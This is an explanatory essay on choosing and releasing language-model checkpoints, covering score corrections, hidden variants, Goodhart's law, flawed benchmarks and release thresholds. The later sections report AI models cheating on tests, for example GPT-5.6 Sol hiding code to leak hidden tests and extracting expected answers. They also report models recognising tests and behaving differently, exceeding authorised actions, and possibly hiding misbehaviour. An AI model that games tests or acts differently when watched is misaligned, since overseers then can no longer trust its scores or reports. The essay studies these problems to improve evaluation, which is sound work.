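Xu and colleagues used this method to estimate that the two models tied for first on SWE-bench Verified scored 0.9 points too high, which puts their corrected scores at 78.3%. The ranking is also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues group models into tiers if their plausible ranks overlap, and 13 of the 173 models are in the top tier.

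The count of 13 models in the top tier depends on how the researchers define the tier. They use the middle 80% of each model's ranks, and using the middle 99% would put 29 models in the top tier. If tasks from the same software project tend to favour the same models, the top tier shrinks to four. The correction to the top score barely changes in that case, so it is more dependable than the tiers.

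Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting the tasks of 14 leaderboards in half 200 times. They ranked and corrected the models on one half, then scored them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It worked less well on very short tests. After correction, the top score was still 3.2 points too high on a 50-task test of instruction following and 1.6 points too low on a 50-task test of airline customer service.

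The bootstrap needs every checkpoint's result on every item, so developers should keep those results and not just the totals. It needs no new answers from any model.

### Which correction to use, and when to use none

Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments with two options and between 20 and 100 participants. They found that the best method depends on the true gap between the options and on what the user needs:

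| Goal | Equally good options | Small or moderate gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score that is right on average | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| The smallest typical error | Bootstrap or shrinkage | Shrinkage or no correction | No correction |
| A reliable 95% interval | Splitting the data once | Specialised interval methods | No correction |

The large gap in these simulations was 1.8 to 4 standard errors of the difference, depending on the number of participants. With a gap that large, luck rarely puts the worse option first. In the ten-checkpoint example, 4 standard errors is almost 6 points. Sibling checkpoints are rarely that far apart, so the developer will usually need to correct the chosen checkpoint's score.

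Berman and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint by the uncorrected scores on all the data. Splitting the data only makes a wrong choice more likely. The developer can therefore choose on all 500 items and correct the chosen checkpoint's score afterwards.

Their experiments gave each option its own participants, whereas checkpoints usually answer the same items. Xu and colleagues tested a setting closer to checkpoint selection by simulating 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with 472 tasks and 173 models. The typical error below is the root mean squared error, which includes the average error and the random variation around it.

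| Correction | Average error of the winner's score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage probably did badly because the 173 models differ so much in ability that h² is high, even though the top models are nearly tied. It should work better among sibling checkpoints. A developer comparing models of very different quality should use the bootstrap, or shrink the top models' scores toward the average of models with similar scores.

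The best method in the table reduced the typical error by only about a fifth. Most of the error comes from whether the tasks happen to be easy or hard, and reanalysing the same tasks can't remove that error.

The ten-checkpoint example shows the same limit. The table assumes that the developer knows h².

| What the developer reports | Average error | Typical error | New items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winning score | +1.1 points | 2.2 points | 0 |
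| The shrunk score | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| The score on 500 fresh items | 0 | 2.0 | 500 |
| The average of the shrunk and fresh scores | 0 | 1.4 | 500 |
| The score on 2,000 fresh items | 0 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

A fresh test of 500 items is about as accurate as shrinkage, which requires no further testing, but the fresh test doesn't depend on an estimate of h². Averaging the two estimates is more accurate than using either alone, because the old items still contain information about the chosen checkpoint once the developer has removed the bias.

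The corrected score of 71.1% is equally accurate whether or not the benchmark predicts deployment success. The true lead of 1.1 points corresponds to a gain of 0.54 points in deployment success at the assumed correlation of 0.5, 0.22 points at a correlation of 0.2, and no gain at a correlation of zero.

### When nobody knows how many variants were tried

Shrinkage and the bootstrap both require the scores of the losing checkpoints, but outsiders usually see only the model a company submits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score would be about 2 points too high on average.

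Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, don't try to guess the number of hidden variants. They calculate how many a published lead could withstand:

1. Divide the model's lead over a competitor by the standard error of that lead. Call the result z.
2. Assume the worst case, in which every hidden variant is exactly as good as the competitor, so that any lead is luck.
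3. Assume a minimum correlation between the luck of any two variants.
4. Calculate the chance that the best of k variants would reach z by luck. The claim survives up to the largest k for which this chance is at most 5%.

Repeating the calculation for different correlations gives a sensitivity curve. For example, a lead might hold for up to 17 hidden variants if their scores have a correlation of at least 0.56, but that claim would fail if the company had tried 27 variants.

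With a single variant, z must be at least 1.64. With 27 variants, Yang and Chen find that the required z is the same as for 5 to 19 independent variants, or about 2.3 to 2.8, depending on the assumed correlation.

The method was applied to 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard, each stating that a model is better than the one ranked just below it. Even before any allowance for hidden variants, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support, and the median z was only 0.17. Models far apart on the list may still differ clearly, but a one-place difference on that leaderboard is almost never evidence that one model is better.

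Hidden variants matter for the few leads large enough to pass the ordinary test. The third-place model's lead is no longer supported if the company tried three or more variants. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead with a z of 3.01 remained significant after every adjustment that Yang and Chen report.

A company could settle the matter by publishing the number of variants it tested and their results on each item. A developer choosing among its own checkpoints should keep the same record, including checkpoints it discarded early.

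### Why the correlation between siblings matters

The overstatement in the chosen checkpoint's score comes only from luck that differs between sibling checkpoints. If the siblings are equally good, the overstatement is proportional to √(1 − ρ_w), where ρ_w is the correlation between the errors in their scores.

Yang and Chen show that a developer can easily measure the wrong correlation. They fine-tuned five variants of a small Qwen2.5 model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. When all the items were pooled, the typical correlation between two variants was 0.90. But the leaderboard ranks models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, and the correlation for that average was 0.46.

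| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 14,042 | 1,319 |
| Share of all items | 91% | 9% |
| Share of the variance in the average score | 9% | 91% |
| Correlation between siblings | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The pooled figure mostly reflects MMLU, which has most of the items. But most of the noise in the average score comes from GSM8K, because it has few items and counts for half. The overstatement is about 2.3 times as large with a correlation of 0.46 as with the pooled figure of 0.90, so a developer who used the pooled figure would correct the score by less than half as much as necessary.

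The right correlation also depends on what a new test would contain. The correlation of 0.46 applies if the test has new questions from the same subjects. When Yang and Chen also varied which MMLU subjects were in the test, the correlation rose to 0.92, probably because siblings tend to be strong in the same subjects.

The relevant figure for the sensitivity curve is the lowest correlation between any two variants. If a company has 26 near-copies and one very different variant, the average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives the company a second real chance at a lucky score.

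### Using the same test set repeatedly

Yang and Chen's curve applies only to a fixed set of variants. Scores can inflate much faster when a developer trains new versions in response to earlier scores and tests them on the same items.

Suppose 100 models answer 500 true-or-false questions by guessing. The best of them will score about 56%. If the developer then reverses every answer of the models that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote will score about 64% on the same questions but only 50% on new ones. Developers rarely do anything so crude, but merging the best checkpoints or adjusting the training data after each test also means making choices based partly on luck in earlier scores.

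*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that the bias from model selection can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms that researchers want to compare. It recommends treating model selection as part of the training procedure and repeating it from scratch in each split of the data, without access to the items used for scoring.

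*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way to use one test set many times. The developer never sees the holdout scores directly. A program compares the score on the developer's own data with the score on the holdout. If they roughly agree, it returns only the developer's own score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After a certain number of such disagreements, the holdout is no longer reliable.

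This protects a developer from large mistakes, but it would be of little use for ranking siblings on 500 items, because the threshold has to be larger than the ordinary noise in the scores and the siblings typically differ by only about 1 point.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, address the case where a program searches for better prompts by testing them on benchmark items. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended:

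1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates and take a pool of items that the search never used.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Give each candidate a weight according to its result on the scoring part.
4. Average the candidates' held-out results using those weights.
5. Repeat with other splits, average the results, and use a bootstrap over the items to get a confidence interval.

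Zhang and colleagues tested 11 open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that reporting the winner's own score could overstate its performance. Doing so could even change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

SIREN would need adjusting for somebody who plans to release a single checkpoint. In the main experiments, each checkpoint's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, which is between 0 and 1. Among ten checkpoints with an average score of 0.70, one that scores 0.722 gets a weight of about 10.2%, compared with 10% under equal weighting. The result is almost the plain average of all ten, and it would understate the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by about a point. A steeper weighting would bring the result closer to that accuracy, but the mathematical guarantees require weights that change smoothly with the scores.

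Heavy reuse of a benchmark does not always distort its scores much. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and co-authors (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark that researchers had used for years, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those that scored higher on the old test generally kept their advantage. If reuse had mainly caused the drop, the newest models should have lost much of their lead. Recht and co-authors concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

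Researchers usually tested ImageNet models on its 50,000 validation images, which give about a tenth of the noise of a 500-item set, and the models ranged widely in accuracy. A developer comparing ten closely related checkpoints on 500 items has much less protection against an inflated score. It can keep using those items for routine comparisons, but it should hold back a separate set and use it to score only the checkpoint it intends to release. If that score leads the developer to train a new version, the next release needs new items.

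## When scores stop tracking the target

A benchmark that predicted deployment success for earlier releases can stop predicting it, even if its items stay the same. This is usually called Goodhart's law, often worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The original version was more specific. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. For checkpoints, the regularity is the relation between benchmark scores and the target. Developers rely on it whenever they use scores to decide which checkpoint to keep or what to train on next.

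*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In the regressional form, choosing a checkpoint for its high score also means choosing whatever makes the score differ from the target, including luck. A developer can allow for this by shrinking the score, as long as the relation between score and target stays the same, but in the extremal, causal and adversarial forms that relation changes.

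### How the relation breaks

An **extremal** failure occurs when the score moves into a range where its old relation to the target no longer holds. Suppose a developer uses a grading model to rate checkpoints. Past releases wrote answers of 100 to 300 words, and longer answers got better ratings and helped users more. A new reinforcement learning run then produces a checkpoint whose answers average 900 words. It gets the best rating yet, but users can't find what they need in its answers. The developer may have fitted a straight line to a relation that was always curved, or the relation may change abruptly at some point, such as when answers no longer fit on a phone screen.

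In a **causal** failure, the developer raises the score without improving the target. Checkpoints that reason better may do better both on a multiple-choice benchmark and with users. But if the developer adds thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, the score may rise by 4 points because the model has learned the format, with no benefit to users. In a similar example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher trains students in test-taking, and scores on two tests are then likely to correlate less than before.

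In the **adversarial** case, someone with different goals responds to the metric. A company that sells training data and earns a bonus for each benchmark point has a reason to supply near-copies of the test questions. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without an outside party. If a program that fakes a test result gets the same reward as one that works, training makes faking more common.

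### How much pressure one choice applies

These failures become more likely the harder a developer pushes on the score. One measure of that pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the checkpoints a selection rule tends to pick with those a random pick would give:

KL = sum of q ln(q / p)

Here p is the chance that a checkpoint is released if we pick at random, and q is the chance if we use the rule. The unit is the nat.

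Picking the top scorer among n candidates is known as best-of-n. Let u be the share of all the checkpoints the training process could produce that a given one outscores. A random pick is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the best of n has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the picks gives

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For ten candidates, this is 2.30 − 0.90, or about 1.4 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper limit; researchers had often treated it as exact. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, regardless of the number of samples. Near-duplicates among ten checkpoints lower the divergence in the same way.

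The divergence also limits how much a choice can improve average quality. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a rule with divergence K can't raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). When K is 1.4 nats, the limit is 1.67 standard deviations, slightly above the 1.54 that a perfect choice among ten achieves.

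The same limit applies to losses. If the benchmark ranked the ten hypothetical checkpoints in exactly the reverse order of their deployment success, the developer would lose 1.54 points on average. A single choice among ten checkpoints can therefore lower average quality only modestly, because training has made them similar.

### When more selection makes the result worse

A rare defect that raises the score is more dangerous. Suppose 1% of the checkpoints a training process can produce exploit a bug in the grading script, which puts them at the top of any ranking even though they are 3 points worse for users than the average checkpoint. For all other checkpoints, the score measures quality perfectly, and quality has a standard deviation of 1 point.

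| Candidates | Divergence, at most | Chance of picking a checkpoint that exploits the bug | Average gain for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 1% | 0.0 points |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 10% | +1.1 points |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 63% | −1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | almost 100% | −3.0 points |

With ten candidates, choosing by score still helps on average. With 100, the developer would do better to pick at random.

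*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the score too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which law applies depends on how often the score and the goal differ by a very large amount.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall with models from the GPT-3 series. Reward models predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores gold. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used these as proxies, either to pick the best of n answers or to train a model by reinforcement learning.

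As the pressure increased, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept improving. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still held for up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats.

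Normally distributed noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but could not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since the selected answers looked less and less like those the proxy had learned from. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The decline remained after a correction for answer length.

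Aouad and colleagues add the amount of evidence to the formula. If the proxy was trained on M comparisons, the possible gain is roughly proportional to √min(ln M, K), so pressure beyond about ln M nats is wasted or harmful. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

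### One choice, many choices and training on the score

In these experiments, Gao and colleagues selected among answers to one question, using a learned proxy that could badly misjudge unfamiliar answers. A developer choosing a checkpoint selects among whole models that resemble each other, often using questions with checkable answers. The divergences in nats aren't comparable either, because one describes which answer a user sees and the other describes which checkpoint a developer releases. The experiments support the general warning, but a developer can't use them to work out how many checkpoints are too many.

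Training on a score applies a different kind of pressure from selecting by it, because training can keep producing more extreme versions, while selection can only pick from what training has already produced. Tian and colleagues chose among six candidates, which limits the selection pressure to 0.96 nats. But one of their selection measures was also the training reward, so up to 125 training iterations had already optimized it before they compared any checkpoints. Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning, but with the logarithm of n in best-of-n selection. They warn against using divergence to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same improvement.

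The effects of selection also add up over releases. Suppose a developer picks the best of ten checkpoints, trains ten new ones from it, and repeats this for five releases. The total divergence can reach 7 nats, about as much as picking the best of 3,000 candidates once. If each round of training adds the same amount of variation, the final score will be about 3.4 standard deviations above what five random choices would give, compared with 1.5 after one round. The developer probably checked the benchmark against outcomes for checkpoints much closer to the starting point.

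### Why fresh data can't repair a misspecified proxy

A fresh test can't reveal a proxy that is wrong in the same way on every sample. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct an extreme case. A decision-maker chooses t between 0 and 1, which for a checkpoint could be the length of training. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to its maximum at t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1.

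The decision-maker has unlimited noise-free data from randomly chosen values of t, and fits a straight line through zero. Suppose t₀ is 0.99 and the maximum outcome is 100 points:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Variation in outcomes that the line explains | 96% |
| Typical error of the line | 5.8 points |
| Setting with the highest predicted outcome | t = 1 |
| Predicted outcome there | 99.5 points |
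| True outcome there | 0 points |

Splitting the data wouldn't help, because a line fitted to the other half would be identical. The error comes from fitting a straight line, and it is largest where that line predicts the best result.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could beat a random one, but the standard evaluation method still reported employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that these real gains are false. After the criticism was shared with them, one group of researchers studying refugee assignment produced new estimates that support a gain without relying on a predictive model.

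Choosing among ten checkpoints is easier because the developer can measure each one's benchmark accuracy directly. But if the developer uses a line fitted to past releases to predict deployment success from that accuracy, the forecast can still be wrong when the new checkpoint is unlike those releases. Adding benchmark items would make the forecast more precise without correcting the error. The developer needs some direct evidence of how the new checkpoint performs on the target, for example from a shadow run.

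### Broken and leaked test items

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs used in several of the studies above, shows how a good benchmark can wear out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

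- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The audited problems were the hard ones, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is lower. But even if all the others were sound, 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, would be flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

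Some models passed flawed tests because test material had leaked into their training data, a problem called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its benchmark score. In its reasoning on one of them, it used the software's release notes to work out an option that the task didn't clearly ask for. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task.

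Contamination from pretraining mostly cancels out when a developer compares checkpoints of the same model, because they were trained on nearly the same text, but flawed benchmark problems may still affect the ranking. If ten checkpoints all solve nearly all the sound problems, their scores will differ mainly on the flawed ones, and the top scorer may just be the checkpoint that guessed a function name the problem never stated.

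OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. On its 731 public tasks, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter had passed, so the filter may have missed some broken tasks.

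A score of 80.3% would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every answer. The score is possible partly because some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers found this in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Lenient tests are worse for checkpoint selection than overly strict ones because they can reward a checkpoint for doing less of the work. They are also harder to notice, since few developers investigate a pass.

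### Cheating during the test

A model may also cheat on a sound test. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

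METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended almost entirely on how it counted the attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

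METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

The choice of how to score cheating can reverse the order of two checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint C solves 350 of 500 items honestly and cheats on 5 others, while checkpoint D solves 340 honestly and cheats on 30. If cheating counts as failure, C leads by 70% to 68%. If it counts as success, D leads by 74% to 71%. Excluding the items where each checkpoint cheated also puts D ahead, by 72% to 71%, because it removes more items that D might have failed. Counting cheating as failure is the safest rule for choosing a checkpoint, although it may understate what D could do honestly.

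In 2022, Gao and colleagues left the adversarial form out of their analysis because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour suggests that developers can no longer assume their models are too weak to do this.

### Checkpoints that recognise a test

Safety tests can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users, and training can change how often this happens. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave 1,000 prompts from an honesty test to successive versions of Olmo 3 and collected three answers to each. Another model judged whether each answer showed any sign that Olmo had recognised a test.

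| Stage of the 32-billion-parameter model | Answers with some sign of recognition |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 6.1% |

Most of the signs in the final model were weak or ambiguous. Recognition in the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version peaked at 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't always keep rising. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported a much steeper increase, from 2% to 20.6% during one training run.

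Two checkpoints with the same safety score could have different failure rates in ordinary use if one recognises tests more often. Suppose an early and a late checkpoint both give harmful answers to 4.9% of test prompts, that neither ever does so when it recognises a test, and that recognition is equally likely on every prompt. Each checkpoint's failure rate in ordinary use is then 4.9% divided by the share of prompts on which it did not recognise the test. This gives 5.0% if the checkpoint recognises the test on 2% of prompts and 6.2% if it does so on 20.6%.

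The true gap could be larger, because a model can detect that it is in a test without mentioning it. In all six models they examined, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations, but it barely predicted which answers would mention a test (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). The pattern may partly reflect the different style of test prompts rather than recognition of a test. Artificially strengthening it made the models mention tests more often, but Heidari and colleagues did not check whether it also made them behave more safely.

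### Checks that reveal drift

A checkpoint that has learned the old benchmark items, or material close to them, should do relatively worse on new items that follow the same rules. Because the new items may simply be harder, the developer should compare two checkpoints on both sets and see whether the lead changes. With 500 old and 500 new items, the change in one checkpoint's lead over a closely related one has a standard error of about 2 points, so only a change of 4 points or more is clearly distinguishable from chance. Private items reduce the risk of leaks, and OpenAI now favours tests that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade. But new items can't reveal that a benchmark measures something other than the developer's real goal.

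The developer should read transcripts for a random sample of passing answers as well as failing ones. If 2% of passes involve cheating, a random sample of 100 passes has an 87% chance of including at least one that does. Transcripts can also show a model drawing on leaked material, as GPT-5.2 did, but they may not reveal that a model recognised the material if it doesn't write this down. METR also worries that further training could teach models to hide misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving. It therefore welcomes OpenAI's practice of not training on the model's written reasoning, because such training would encourage the model to conceal its intentions there.

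If two tests of the same skill start to rank checkpoints differently, at least one of them has probably stopped tracking that skill. The tests should use different items and grading methods, because two tests that share a grading model may agree only because both favour long answers. Ten sibling checkpoints are too few for a reliable comparison. Even if two benchmarks measured exactly the same ability, with a reliability ratio of 0.5 each, the correlation between their scores could easily fall anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9. Comparing results over several releases is more reliable.

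**A benchmark score can rise while a second measure stays flat.** Suppose the benchmark score rises by 5 points over several releases. In the ten-checkpoint example, one point of true accuracy goes with half a point of deployment success, so success should rise by about 2.5 points. If reviewers grade 2,000 user tasks per release and find no change, the result falls short of that prediction by about 1.7 standard errors. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the benchmark has failed. The second measure may have reached its ceiling, or users may have started bringing harder tasks. Rescoring the old and new checkpoints on the same recent tasks would rule out harder tasks as the cause.

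## Deciding on release before the target is known

After choosing a checkpoint and correcting its score, the developer still has to decide whether to release it. The developer will learn how well it serves users only once they have it, but can rule out unacceptable checkpoints before release, release gradually and make the decision easy to reverse.

1. Before looking at any scores, write down minimum requirements for safety and reliability. For each one, fix the test, the number of trials and the pass mark.
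2. Drop every checkpoint that fails a requirement, however high its average score.
3. Rank the rest by benchmark score, and treat any checkpoint within about one standard error of the leader as tied with it.
4. Choose among the tied checkpoints on other grounds, such as safety margin or cost. Keep a runner-up and the previous model ready to run.
5. Release to a small share of users, then widen the release in stages.
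6. Before the first stage, fix the results that will trigger a rollback, meaning a return to the previous model, and name the person who will order it.

Treating near-ties as ties sacrifices little deployment success. In the ten-checkpoint example, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 1.45 points. About half of a measured lead is real, and each point of true accuracy goes with half a point of deployment success, so a measured lead of 1.45 points corresponds to less than 0.4 points of deployment success.

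The runner-up helps if a fault affects only the chosen checkpoint. But the two checkpoints share most of their training and often their faults, so the previous model is usually the safer fallback.

### When a requirement outweighs a higher score

Suppose checkpoint A scores 1.2 points higher than checkpoint B on the benchmark but causes one more serious failure in every 10,000 tasks. The lead corresponds to about 0.3 percentage points of deployment success, or 30 more successful tasks in 10,000. A is therefore better only if one serious failure does less harm than 30 ordinary ones. That may be true of a badly wrong restaurant recommendation, but not of a deleted customer database.

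A fixed requirement makes sense when a failure is severe, hard to undo or harmful to people who never chose to use the assistant. Speed and cost are better weighed against the average score, because a fixed limit could exclude an excellent checkpoint that misses it slightly. Noise can also make a checkpoint fail a requirement that it actually meets. With a pass mark of 70% on a 500-item test, a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 71% fails about 30% of the time.

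Some developers require a new model to do no worse than the previous one on safety tests. By luck alone, an equally safe model will do worse on about half of them, so it will fail at least one of two independent tests about 75% of the time. Allowing a small drop reduces these false alarms, but five releases that each lose 1 point add up to a 5-point loss, so a developer who allows drops also needs a fixed minimum score.

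Sometimes no checkpoint passes, and the developer should be prepared to keep the previous model. When this happened with the Tamil model Agaram, its developers waived a requirement instead. A waiver can be reasonable if the requirement turns out to be badly designed, but the developer should write down the reason before the release.

### How many clean trials a rare failure takes

If a checkpoint fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures at the 95% confidence level, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

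| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

To pass reliably, a checkpoint needs a true failure rate far below the limit. At a rate of 1 in 30,000, it has a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

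The trials must also resemble real use and differ from each other. Running 300 prompts 100 times each gives 30,000 answers but covers only 300 situations. If the grader misses half of all failures, the developer needs 60,000 clean trials instead of 30,000.

OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement, but a model with a true rate of 3% could still score 0% in a test of 100 cases. In a later update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

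### Repeated attempts to pass

A checkpoint that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-trial test by luck. If a developer submits ten such checkpoints and tests each on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Retesting one checkpoint until it passes has the same effect.

To keep the overall chance at 5% across ten attempts, the developer would have to require about 53,000 clean trials each time. If it retests the same checkpoint, it should add the new trials to the old ones so that earlier failures still count.

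A developer who has trained a new version to fix the failures needs new prompts to test it. If the training data included the prompts the earlier version failed on, rerunning them mainly shows whether the new version has learned those particular cases.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Ordinary mistakes are common enough to measure before release, but an average score can hide how inconsistent a model is. Suppose two checkpoints both answer 97% of questions correctly. The first has a 3% chance of failing each time it attempts any question, so it gets the same question right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The second always fails the same 3% of questions and always solves the rest, so it gets 97% of questions right all four times. The second is easier to manage because the developer can find its weak spots and warn users about them.

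Google DeepMind released a benchmark of this kind of consistency in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 text and image prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions. The main score, family pass^4, measures how consistently a model succeeds across repeated runs and across the versions in a family.

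| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Single attempts answered correctly | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved when one success in repeated attempts is enough | 100% |
| Families solved consistently | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

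Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt for the exam only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure by a leading model would look absurd. This makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions, especially for those five models, so it does not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

Visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers, so the scores are less informative about an assistant that handles only text. The exam also doesn't test tool use or longer conversations.

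With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is too large to distinguish most sibling checkpoints. A developer could instead apply the same design to its own users' tasks by writing several versions of each task and running every version repeatedly.

### What a live comparison can detect

Once a checkpoint passes its requirements, the developer can give it to some users at random and compare their results with those of users who keep the previous model. To detect a difference d between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

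n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

users, counting one task per user. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes that the previous model succeeds 90% of the time.

| New model's success rate | Users needed in each group | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of occurring at least once in a group of that size |
|---|---|---|
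| 85% | 700 | 1 in 230 |
| 88% | 3,800 | 1 in 1,300 |
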